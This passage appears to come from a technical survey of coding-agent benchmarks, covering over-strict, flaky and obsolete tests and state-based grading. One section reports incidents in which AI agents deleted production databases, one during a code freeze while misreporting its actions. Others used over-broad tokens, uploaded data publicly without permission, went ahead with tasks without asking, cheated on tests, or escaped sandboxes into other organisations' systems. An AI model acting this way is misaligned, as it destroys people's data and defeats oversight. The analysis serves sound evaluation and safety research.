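Another approach is to remove edits that the request didn't need. Goel and colleagues asked models to justify each part of their own patches and drop what they couldn't justify. This removed 36% of the unneeded code, and about two-thirds of what the models dropped was unneeded. Deleting every block that the agent's own tests and the old tests could pass without removed 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of the deleted blocks were needed, and 11% of the patches no longer passed the benchmark's tests. Old tests don't check new features, so they can still pass after needed code is deleted.

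The tests that agents write along with their patches caught 68% of the artificial bugs, including 23% of those that the benchmark's tests had missed. But *Patch correctness in automated program repair* warns that an agent that has misunderstood a request will write tests with the same misunderstanding.

Tests generated by comparing patches, or by checking the suite against deliberate faults, can find damage that nobody thought to test for, but they tend to focus on code near the edit. *SWE-ABS* analyzes only the function or class that the patch changes, so it can miss damage in another module that relies on that code. PatchDiff follows calls across files, but tries at most ten functions, starting with the nearest.

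Stronger tests can also reject correct patches. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 82,579 patches for 619 tasks in *SWEPatchTest* so that researchers can measure whether a generated test suite accepts correct patches and rejects wrong ones. A suite that fails on the old code and passes with the reference patch may be unreliable at both.

All of these strengthened tests treat the reference patch as the standard of correctness. PatchDiff repairs its tests until they pass with the reference patch, *UTBoost* calls that patch the ground truth, and *SWE-ABS* derives its deliberate faults from it. This works well when the developers were right and the request specifies the behavior being tested. But suppose the shop's developers had carelessly merged Patch B. The tool would flag Patch A because it returns 0 for `apply_discount(5, 8)` while the reference returns −3, and a test built from the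 reference would reject Patch A, the only patch that kept the price floor. Even a full test suite depends on the reference in this way if the grader ignores every test that the reference patch fails.

Outside benchmarks, there is usually no reference patch, but a tool can compare the new program with the old one, which is closer to what the preservation constraint requires. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) generates tests aimed at the changed code and found differences in behavior in 78.2% of the pull requests it was tried on. It also helped find regressions that earlier tools had missed. Most pull requests are supposed to change something, so a person still has to decide which differences the request permits. For Patch B, such a tool might report that `"10%"` now works, which the shop asked for, and that an eight-dollar discount on a five-dollar item now gives −3, which it didn't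 ask for.

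## Correct changes that the tests reject

Stronger test suites catch more patches like Patch B, but a suite can also reject a patch that does nothing wrong. It then forbids a change that the license *L* permits. Four kinds of test do this:

- Some check how the code is written. If an old test calls a private helper function `_subtract`, a patch that folds the helper into `apply_discount` fails, even though every price stays the same.
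- Some check a requirement that nobody stated, such as the exact wording of a new error message.
- Some pass on one run or machine and fail on another, whatever the patch does.
- Some check old behavior that the request makes obsolete, such as a test that expects `"10%"` to raise an error.

### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks: 35.5% had tests that enforced details of one implementation, 18.8% had tests that checked behavior the issue didn't mention, and 5.1% had other problems.

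The task pylint-4551 is an example of the most common flaw. The issue is a request for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python classes, to read type hints. The developers' patch added a function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it by name. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails as soon as Python tries to load the test file.

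The original pull request for sympy-18199 fixed three problems with one function, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. Models often fixed that one and failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because a strong model often failed them, so the 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks have no such flaws, the 82 flawed tasks are 16% of SWE-bench Verified.

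In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in July, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. A review by software agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). In one task, the instructions specify one space at the start of a line, but the hidden test expects two.

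Not all of these tasks have tests that reject correct patches. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers most often chose weak tests, which let incomplete solutions pass, as the main problem. OpenAI's convincing explanation for the strict tests is that developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one particular change, not to set a standard that any correct solution could meet.

### How far this applies to pass-to-pass tests

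The examples OpenAI published all concern tests of new behavior, and its percentages don't separate those tests from pass-to-pass tests.

Tests of old behavior can end up labeled fail-to-pass. When an updated test file imports a name that the old code lacks, none of its tests can run, including any that the project has had for years. They all pass once the reference patch is applied, so SWE-bench's procedure labels them all fail-to-pass. *SWE-Factory* (2025) describes a task in which a missing name kept all 21 tests from running until the reference patch supplied it. An agent that chose another name would fail every test in such a file, even those for old behavior it had preserved.

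Apart from such cases, the evidence against pass-to-pass tests is limited. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited 2,001 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks. Two language models rated every assertion in the fail-to-pass tests. For each suspicious assertion, an agent wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed from the reference patch in the detail the assertion checked. In 1,091 tasks (55%), the tests rejected a fix that the models considered reasonable.

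Yet 98.3% of the alternative fixes passed every pass-to-pass test. The researchers examined a pass-to-pass test only when it rejected a patch that had passed all the new tests, and they found just three tasks in which such a test required the old behavior. The agents could see the reference patch and changed little besides the suspicious detail, so more independent solutions would probably fail old tests more often.

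*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two language models to rate the fail-to-pass tests of whole benchmarks. Both models rated the tests too strict in 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. On the flagged Verified tasks, 90% of the failing patches from 30 leading submissions broke no pass-to-pass test, compared with 51% on tasks that neither model flagged. Nobody checked how many of the patches that broke a pass-to-pass test did so for a good reason.

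Pass-to-pass tests should wrongly reject fewer correct changes, for two reasons. They exclude any old test that the reference patch breaks, and the agent can usually read the rest. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a test that requires the exact wording of a warning is a fair regression test but unfair to an agent that was never told the wording. So a test that is unfair when developers first add it can be fair in later tasks, when it is already in the repository.

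### Why METR found so few wrong rejections

METR also gave its maintainers 31 patches that the grader had rejected, covering 27 issues. The maintainers found a valid patch for only one of those issues (3.7%). METR cites this result to support its main analysis, which assumes that maintainers would reject any patch the grader rejects.

METR's result doesn't contradict OpenAI's, because OpenAI looked for tests that could reject some valid solution, while METR's maintainers judged particular patches. An agent's patch may well be wrong even when the tests are too strict. The maintainers also applied the standard for merging code, so they could reject a patch that worked but was badly written. They turned down about a third of the original human patches by that standard.

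The samples were also chosen differently. OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, not a random draw. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

### Tests whose results vary

Flaky tests are a more clearly documented problem for pass-to-pass tests. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found flaky tests in 34 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks. For those tasks, it used the majority result of 11 test runs per patch. If a correct patch fails 10% of runs at random, a majority of 11 runs rejects it about 0.03% of the time.

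Running every test 11 times takes a lot of compute during training, so builders usually remove unstable tasks beforehand. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) kept a task only if three runs gave identical results. This removed 6.8% of the tasks from SWE-Gym and 9.4% from SWE-rebench, another training collection. Most of the discarded SWE-Gym tasks had tests that depended on the order of items in a set, on Python's random hashing, or on time zones.

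Such filters can miss tests that are stable on one machine and unstable on another. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) re-ran 137 tests on different hardware from an earlier study that had labeled them flaky. Only 62 gave varying results, and 61 of the others passed every time in up to 100 runs. A filter run on that hardware would have kept those 61 tests, which could still fail elsewhere.

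The grading software can also cause correct patches to fail. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a revision of the benchmark, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) discarded 16 tasks because their lists of graded tests named a whole file, so any flaky or unrelated failure in that file would fail a correct patch. For Go projects, the old grader ran every test in the repository and sometimes exceeded memory or time limits. The researchers fixed this by limiting the test runs for 253 tasks to the packages that contained the graded tests.

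Following the advice to run the full suite makes a correct patch more likely to fail by chance. If each test fails at random once in a thousand runs, the chance that a correct patch fails at least one test is about 5% with 51 tests and about 63% with 1,000. A grader that runs the full suite therefore has to investigate failures before counting them against the patch.

### Tests that the request makes obsolete

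Human developers regularly deal with tests that are wrong or out of date. Labuschagne, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2017) studied failed test runs in the histories of 61 open-source projects. They found that 13% of the failures were flaky. Of the rest, 74% came from bugs in the program and 26% from incorrect or obsolete tests. Altogether, about 36% of the failures did not reveal a bug.

*Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case from jsoup, a Java library for processing HTML. The developers corrected how it indents certain elements by changing a single method. Old tests in several packages then failed because they compared the library's output with text indented the old way.

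Tests that compare a program's entire output with a saved copy are especially prone to rejecting correct changes. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026) reports a case from Catch2, a testing framework for C++, in which an agent added tests that correctly reproduced a bug. The new tests changed the totals in Catch2's output, so an existing saved-output test failed even with the reference patch applied.

SWE-bench would ignore the jsoup failures because the reference patch causes them too. It would still fail a valid solution that breaks a different old test, as in the earlier example where Patch A accepts `"10"`. Ordinary work has no reference patch, so the agent itself has to decide whether a failing test is obsolete or indicates a regression.

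Refactoring, which restructures code without changing what it does, can also break tests that depend on the old structure. Kashiwa, Shimizu and colleagues examined 615,196 test cases in *Does Refactoring Break Tests and to What Extent?* According to KAKEN's *2021 Fiscal Year Research-status Report* on the project, refactoring broke only about 2.5% of them. Still, a single broken test is enough to fail a patch.

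### What wrong rejections teach an agent

Over-strict tests can have measurable effects on training. In one SWE-Gym task, the issue asks the pandas data library to warn users about an outdated kind of input but doesn't give the wording. The hidden test requires the developers' exact sentence. Zhang and colleagues examined a group of eight attempts, all of which added a warning. The two that used the developers' sentence passed, and four others failed only because of their wording. Training on this group therefore favors reproducing the sentence, which a model may know from seeing the original fix.

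Tests of unstated requirements can reward unrequested changes. In another task, the test requires a second feature that the issue never mentions. Of 40 attempts during training, 30 did what the issue asked but received no reward. The only rewarded attempt did more than the issue asked. An agent that learned from such tasks to add unrequested features would be more likely to violate the preservation constraint.

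The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 512 original tasks and, separately, on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. Training on the audited tasks gave scores 2.4 percentage points higher on tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, averaged over three runs. Dropping tasks that the model never solved gave no such gain on average. Those tasks often had faulty tests, but they had little influence on training because nearly every attempt earned the same reward of 0.

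These results concern fail-to-pass tests, so the effects of training with over-strict pass-to-pass tests have to be inferred. If an old test calls `_subtract`, a patch that removes the helper scores 0, and one that leaves it in place but unused scores 1. Training on many such tasks would encourage an agent to keep dead code, avoid refactoring that the request needs, and add compatibility layers that keep an old interface working alongside a new one even when nobody uses the old one. Later developers would have to read and maintain all this code, and the shop could end up with two ways of calculating a price that give different answers.

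Current agents don't seem reluctant to refactor. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) found that their patches frequently contain unnecessary or unsafe refactoring. In *Agentic Refactoring* (2025), 36.6% of agents' refactorings were in commits whose messages didn't mention refactoring. But an agent could still learn to avoid refactorings that break old tests, since the reward penalizes only those.

### Remedies

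One remedy is to add the missing requirement to the request. Zhang and colleagues tried this for 588 tasks, and 184 of the repaired tasks passed their checks. In one task, adding a single sentence raised successful attempts from zero to seven out of eight. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote the issues for 1,233 of the 17,861 training tasks they audited because the tests required behavior that the issues didn't mention. But if a test depends on a private function name, stating the requirement gives away part of the solution.

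The person requesting a change could declare which existing behavior may change, as in a change contract. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) describes Testora, a tool that uses the written description of a change to help detect regressions. A declaration of allowed changes can only cover effects that its author foresaw. Someone who asks jsoup's developers for better indentation may not know which other outputs will change.

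Loosening the tests is riskier. Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified, and 61% of the 2,186 patches that had failed only fail-to-pass tests then passed. But when they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of such patches also passed. Many of the patches they inspected from this second group fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

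Letting agents update obsolete tests would solve the problem if agents could identify those tests reliably. Otherwise, an agent that wrote Patch B could change the expected checkout total from 0 to −3. Shang and colleagues asked seven agent setups to find the tests affected by a code change. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of affected tests an agent finds with the share of its choices that are right, were only 46% to 49%. *REACCEPT* (2024) reported that the language model it used tended to treat related tests as obsolete after any code change.

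A correct change can also fail because it conflicts with the hidden test patch. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 failed because the patch could not be applied to a test data file that the agent had edited. In one of these tasks, every correct solution had to update the file. Dan and colleagues fixed this by restoring such files before adding the hidden tests.

Human review is the most thorough remedy, but it is slow. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging problems that automated audits had flagged in 200 tasks, about two hours per task. Whenever they rewrote a request, a second engineer had to solve the task from the new text alone and pass the hidden tests. In total, 480 of the 731 tasks were repaired or removed, including those changed by automated repairs and a final review. Claude Opus 5 then solved 99.4% of the 642 that remained.

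This much work is feasible for a benchmark but hard to repeat for tens of thousands of training tasks. Outside benchmarks, an agent that finds a test that seems obsolete can leave it failing, explain the conflict, and let the person who made the request decide. On SWE-bench, a patch that leaves such a test failing scores 0 if the test is on the pass-to-pass list.

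## Data loss, misuse of permissions and other harm outside the code

The tests and reviews described so far all examine the patch. But a coding agent also runs commands, which can delete data, use passwords, send messages or start programs without leaving any trace in the patch.

### A correct patch and an empty database

Suppose the shop's repository also has a file called `test_orders.py`. Its one test saves an order and checks that the database then contains exactly one. The shop never set up a separate database for testing, so the tests connect to the one that holds its customers' orders. An agent gets the request for percentage discounts and works as follows:

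1. It writes Patch A, which keeps the price floor.
2. It runs the full test suite, as a careful developer would. The discount tests pass, but the order test fails because it finds 4,313 orders instead of one.
3. It assumes that the other orders are old test data and runs the project's reset command, which deletes every table and creates empty ones.
4. It runs the suite again, and everything passes.
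5. It submits Patch A.

The grader takes a fresh copy of the old repository, applies Patch A and runs the three discount tests. All three pass, so the score is 1. That score is correct for the patch, but it doesn't reflect the 4,312 orders the shop has lost.

Another agent might have checked which database the tests were using and created a temporary one instead. It would have submitted the same patch and earned the same score. The score of a run *r* is *S*(*D*(*r*)), where *D*(*r*) is the patch it produces, so two runs that end in the same patch always score the same, whatever else happened in them.

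The formula for the preservation constraint compares the program before and after the change, and Patch A satisfies it for every numeric discount. Here the agent did the damage while working, so the constraint must also cover the agent's actions. Anything outside the repository, such as the number of stored orders, must be the same after the run as before it unless the request permits a change.

Benchmarks discard the rest of the run because grading on a fresh copy makes results repeatable and makes it harder for an agent to tamper with its own grade. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, stops any processes the agent left running before it grades the work. It records some suspicious changes outside the patch, such as altered system packages, but does so to catch cheating.

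A benchmark's container also rarely holds anything valuable, so resetting a database there is harmless and may even be the right thing to do. The missing check matters once the same agent works with real data.

### Deleted databases

In the best-known real case, which resembles the shop's, the coding agent of the software company Replit deleted the production database (the one used by the live service) of a business called SaaStr in July 2025. It did this during a code freeze, when nobody should change the software, and it also misreported what it had done. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the user had told the agent many times to change nothing without permission, and that Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion.

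The researchers rebuilt the case as a small repository, gave it to five models, including GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked them to fix a broken search in a demo application. According to a README file, the tests and the live site shared a database. The test setup recreated one of its tables, so running the tests erased 1,206 production records. The models erased these records in about half of the sessions, but erased none in 15 control sessions where the tests used a temporary database.

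In this version, running the existing tests, which is the standard way to avoid regressions, destroys the data even if the agent never decides to reset anything.

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports a second case, from April 24, 2026, in which an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS with a single call to its cloud provider. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies, and some of those companies could not find records for customers arriving to collect cars.

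According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of a system for trying out changes, when it had a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix this itself with an access token that was meant for a limited purpose but gave broad permissions. The backups were on the same storage volume as the data, and the most recent restore point was months old.

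Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) describes the task differently, as routine infrastructure work that included a command to clean up unused resources. The difference matters because a request to clean up permits some deletions. The article also quotes the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that nobody had asked it to delete anything. The explanation is weak evidence, since a model can write a plausible account of a mistake whether or not it is true.

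In July 2026, Antipov reported a third case, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one (*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*). Backups restored only part of the data.

### How common such incidents are

Wang, Alam and colleagues cataloged 199 incidents involving AI agents of all kinds, 72 of which caused harm outside tests and demonstrations. Of those 72, 62 involved no attacker. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases. The usual causes were acting on the wrong target, such as a live database instead of a test one (23 cases), and taking a drastic step that would have required a confirmation or a limit if a person had been doing it (21 cases).

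*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 records, separates events that harmed someone from demonstrations of what an agent could be made to do. Headlines are an unreliable guide to these events. The researchers compared 253 records with the most detailed sources they could find and corrected 76. Two more conflicted with their sources. One involved a headline blaming an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

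In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 problem reports that users filed about 13 coding models and tools. They confirmed 547 safety failures during ordinary work and rated 326 of them high or critical in severity. The failures included 134 destructive operations and 100 cases in which an agent got around an access restriction.

These counts don't give a failure rate, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong, and people are more likely to report a session that lost a database than one that went well. But more than 65% of the failures occurred during bug fixes, setup or configuration, and most SWE-bench Verified tasks are also bug fixes.

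### Where the effects land

The table lists effects that a patch-only grader misses, grouped by where they occur. For each, it gives what a test could check in principle and why suites seldom check it.

| Where the effect lands | What a test could check | Why suites rarely check it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data | The orders table has the same rows as before the run | Tests usually create their own data, so that leftovers from earlier runs can't affect the result |
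| Access rights and credentials | File permissions, user roles and active keys are the same as before | Tests of permissions check what the program lets its users do, not what the agent did |
| Other people's work and version history | Every branch has the same commits, and unsaved work still exists | The grader's fresh copy has no colleagues' branches or unsaved work in it |
| Messages and purchases | A stand-in for the mail or payment service received nothing | The stand-in records what the program sends during the test, not what the agent sent earlier |
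| Shared computing resources | No extra processes, servers or storage remain | The grader starts from a clean container, and rented cloud servers are outside it |
| Private information | No confidential data left the machine | Copying data leaves the original unchanged, so the test would need a log of network traffic |

Most of these checks are easy to write. Counting the rows in a table, for example, takes one line of code. But a conventional test runs after the work is over, on a different copy of the system, with no record of the earlier state. To detect the missing orders, it would need access to the database the agent used and a row count from before the run.

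Changes to access rights are particularly easy to miss because Git, the version-control program most projects use to produce patches, records no file permissions except whether a file is executable. An agent could make a file of customer addresses readable by every user of the computer without changing the patch. The patch also omits edits outside the repository. In one case that Al Hasan and Biswas collected, an agent left its authorized directory and modified source files in a different repository.

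Ordinary tests can sometimes catch damage to other people's work. In another of their cases, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code, losing 23 days of work. If an agent submits such a deletion as part of its patch, tests of the deleted code will fail. But if the agent overwrites a colleague's unsaved edits, the grader's copy contains nothing to compare them with. Benchmarks make damage to others' work even harder to test for by deliberately removing history. *sudo L7* gives agents no history from before the starting point so that they can't look up the answer, which also leaves them no history to damage.

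A request may permit an agent to spend money without specifying how much. One developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a small dataset. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month, and the developer found out six months later from a bill of $2,400. Al Hasan and Biswas put the reasonable cost at roughly $30. A test could compare the bill with a spending limit, but only if someone had set that limit first.

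Shared computers require a similar judgment, since every agent uses some processing power. In one incident, an agent noticed a process using about four processor cores (401% of one core) and then started more background servers. Tests of the finished code would not have detected this problem, because the servers were not part of the code.

Data disclosure is the hardest effect to detect, because copying a file does not change it. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, Axios, September 2026) reports on cases that the company made public, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* summarizes them. In two, models uploaded task data or an image to public file-hosting services without asking the user, to get citations or search results. In another, agents working together shared a workbook through a public service, although their instructions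 were to use only local files. In all these cases, the finished work could be flawless, and comparing the user's files before and after would show no loss.

### Acting without permission

An agent can also exceed its permissions without deleting or disclosing anything. OpenAI tests for this before releasing a model and calls the property "scope authorization". According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), the company scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. The model also at times failed to report accurately what it had and hadn't done.

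Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a reprint of the Wall Street Journal's article, adds that the same model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. A model can evidently complete more tasks while respecting limits less, and a grader that measures only completion would have recorded an improvement.

That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed more serious cases, in which agents had left their test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* (December 2026) reports that the European Commission plans to open proceedings against both companies, possibly before the end of the month. The Commission has confirmed only that it asked them for information. Most of the incidents occurred during cybersecurity tests rather than requests to edit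 a program, but they show that an agent can affect systems far beyond the work it submits.

### Sandboxes, backups and access limits

Access limits may seem a better protection against such harm than any grader, and the PocketOS case supports this view. A token restricted to its intended purpose would have blocked the deletion, and a confirmation step might have blocked it too. With backups on a separate volume, the deletion would have caused only a brief outage. These measures work with any model, regardless of its training, and they also protect against human mistakes. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, mainly blames an industry that connects agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards.

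Wang, Alam and colleagues also found experimental support for this. When they added safeguards to the incidents they had rebuilt, the five models caused no harm in incidents where the user had to confirm an action or the system tracked the flow of data.

Written instructions are a poor substitute for such limits. An email assistant in the same catalog was told to suggest deletions but not to make any. It lost that instruction when it condensed its record of a long session, and then deleted more than 200 emails. A permission setting would still have applied after the instruction was lost.

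But someone has to set the limits correctly, and the incidents happened where nobody had. Some tasks also need dangerous permissions. An agent restructuring the shop's orders table needs permission to change it, and that permission usually allows wrong changes too. Backups can restore orders, but they can't withdraw an email or make a disclosed password secret again.

Sandboxes, which confine an agent to an isolated environment, can also fail. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, concluded that sandboxes alone were not enough and recommended closer monitoring. In Doan and Anderson's *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*, a developer of the test recalls that models had cheated on it before but had always stayed inside the sandbox.

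Improving the agent and improving the limits on it both reduce the risk of damage. If an agent attempts something destructive in a share *q* of its tasks, and the limits fail to stop a share *r* of those attempts, it does damage in a share *q* × *r* of tasks. With *q* at one in 1,000 and *r* at one in 10, the chance of at least one loss in 10,000 tasks is about 63%. Cutting either *q* or *r* to a tenth of its value lowers this chance to about 10%.

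This assumes that the agent's behavior doesn't affect how often the limits fail, which is doubtful if the agent tries to get around them to finish its task. The trouble at PocketOS began when credentials didn't work, so the agent found a token that did. If training makes agents more persistent in this way, *q* and *r* both rise.

A reward based only on the patch gives an agent no reason to avoid damage outside the code. Suppose that resetting the database when tests fail raises an agent's chance of submitting a passing patch from 50% to 60%, because a clean test run makes real mistakes easier to see. If a passing patch earns a reward of 1, resetting raises the average reward by 0.1 per attempt, and deleting the orders in the database does not lower it. Checking which database the tests use takes extra steps and adds no reward.

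Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors found a comparable gap in the scoring of the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of a Fortune article, an agent that couldn't solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or got caught cheating. Trying to cheat therefore carried no extra penalty, and Knox thinks this was probably one cause of what the agents did. Unlike that test's grader, which had a way to detect the cheating, a grader that checks only the patch can't detect a deleted database.

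The argument from incentives has limits because not penalizing harm is different from rewarding it, and a model can learn restraint from other parts of its training. On the 63 rebuilt incidents that Wang, Alam and colleagues could run with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, that model caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models.

Another of their experiments suggests that agents avoid much of the harm if a warning states the consequence, but not if it states only the fact behind it. After each tool output, they added a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would delete the production database. Harm fell for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the harm remained when the note stated only the fact, and harm stayed at 83% or more when a note of the same length didn't mention the hazard. In the Replit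 reconstruction, the README said that the tests and the live site shared a database, but an agent still had to work out that running the tests would erase records. A reward that depended on the records surviving would give the agent a reason to work that out.

Penalties can also make an agent too cautious. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the company has to find the right line between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a task becomes difficult. If a grader penalized every database command, agents would learn to stop and ask before doing routine work. A grader that inspects the results can be more selective. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), for example, counts deleting unrelated files as unintended harm, but not a harmless choice within the authority the user gave the agent.

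## Checking the state of the whole system

Unlike the shop's tests, a state-based grader has a record of what the database held before the agent started. It copies the system's databases, files and settings before the task and again afterwards, then compares the two copies. The agent fails if anything has changed that the task didn't permit.

### Required, permitted and actual changes

Let *C* be the set of changes between the two copies. Each change adds a record, removes one, or alters one field of one. Let *R* be the changes that the task requires. The license *L* is now the set of changes that the task permits, and it includes everything in *R*. The agent passes if

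*R* ⊆ *C* and *C* \ *L* = ∅

The condition *R* ⊆ *C* means that the agent made every required change, which is what fail-to-pass tests check. *C* \ *L* is the set of changes that happened without permission, and requiring it to be empty serves the same purpose as pass-to-pass tests.

Suppose a customer returns a $30 lamp to the shop, and an agent is asked to refund the lamp order, number 1041. The same customer also has order 1042, for a $45 chair. The agent looks up orders by the customer's name and refunds both.

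| Change | Required | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1041 goes from "paid" to "refunded" | Yes | Yes |
| A $30 refund appears for order 1041 | Yes | Yes |
| The "last updated" time of order 1041 changes | No | Yes |
| Order 1042 goes from "paid" to "refunded" | No | No |
| A $45 refund appears for order 1042 | No | No |
| The "last updated" time of order 1042 changes | No | No |

*C* contains all six changes, and *C* \ *L* contains the last three, so the agent fails. A test that checked only order 1041 would pass the agent, because that order was refunded.

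A test suite protects only the behavior that someone wrote a test for, whereas this rule protects everything in the copies except what someone listed in *L*. Nobody therefore has to foresee that an agent might refund order 1042. In effect, the rule applies the common sense law of inertia to a database. However, the grader's author has to list every harmless by-product of a correct refund, such as the new "last updated" time, or correct agents will fail.

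### AppWorld and τ-bench

Two benchmarks from 2024 made this kind of grading well known. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, which agents operate by writing code. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) describes a task in which the agent must send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The tests check which database tables changed, whether the agent edited or deleted any existing requests, and whether each new request matches a share that someone owes. The agent can reach this result by any method. Of the 8,190 baseline runs that AppWorld's developers released in 2024, 1,277 (16%) passed.

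In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for a shop or an airline, and a language model plays the customer. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, define the reward as

*r* = *r*ₐ × *r*ₒ

where *r*ₐ is 1 if the final database is identical to the one that the correct actions produce, and *r*ₒ is 1 if the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle. The agent passes only if that return is the sole change to the database and its messages mention two amounts, $54.04 and $41.64.

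GPT-4o passed about 61% of the 115 retail tasks and 35% of the 50 airline tasks. Its chance of passing a retail task on all eight of eight attempts was about 25%.

An exact match leaves no room between *R* and *L*, so each task must have only one correct outcome. If a customer doesn't name a payment method, for example, several final databases could be correct. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times to find such ambiguities and rewrote the instructions to remove them. They also point out that a pass may not be enough for success. If an agent processes a return without first asking the customer to confirm it, the agent breaks the shop's policy but produces the same database as one that asked.

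### Errors in the graders

A grader that compares databases can still miss a repeated change. Abrich took correct runs of 48 AppWorld tasks and repeated the last action that changed data. In the dinner task, this sends one coworker the same payment request twice. The tests match each new request to the share its receiver owes but don't count the requests, so the duplicate passes. The same happened in six tasks, built from two of the 16 templates that Abrich examined. The license therefore has to specify how many records an agent may add and what they may contain. Otherwise two $30 refunds for order 1041 could both count as permitted.

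WorkArena, a benchmark of browser tasks in business software, uses a script in the web page to record when an agent fills in a field outside the task, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the record. When the grader was called once after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field.

None of the omissions or wrong values that Abrich introduced led to an undeserved pass in either benchmark. The graders checked for required changes more reliably than they checked for extra ones. Abrich designed the edits after reading the graders' code, so these results don't estimate how often agents pass despite making extra changes. Twenty-nine of AppWorld's 2024 baseline runs repeated a payment request, and all 29 failed.

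Errors in the expected result can also make correct agents fail. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a τ-bench task whose official solution exchanges an item for an identical one, although the shop's policy requires a different option, so an agent that follows the policy fails. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has since corrected many tasks, partly with the help of outside audits (*𝜏³-Bench*).

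A grader can also credit an agent with changes that the reference solution made. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a grader that runs the reference solution in the agent's own database to work out the expected result, and doesn't restore the database afterwards. The benchmark's own software never reads the database again, so its scores are correct. But a separate program later graded the runs from that database, and it passed an agent that had only said goodbye because the reference solution's changes were there. Working out the expected result in a separate copy of the database avoids this.

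### Later benchmarks

Leading models now pass more than 80% of the tasks in τ-bench's older domains, according to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*. They do much worse on a newer set of banking tasks, where the agent has to find the rules in 698 documents. GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of these on the first attempt and 20.6% on all four attempts. Many models carried out the correct actions and then added something the customer hadn't asked for, such as a fraud dispute on top of a replacement card.

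Not every successor kept the full comparison. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added telephone-support tasks in which the simulated customer can also act, for example by turning off airplane mode. The grader for these tasks applies only the *R* half of the rule, checking specific conditions such as whether the customer's service is connected. An agent that restored the connection but also changed the customer's plan would pass unless one of the conditions covered the plan.

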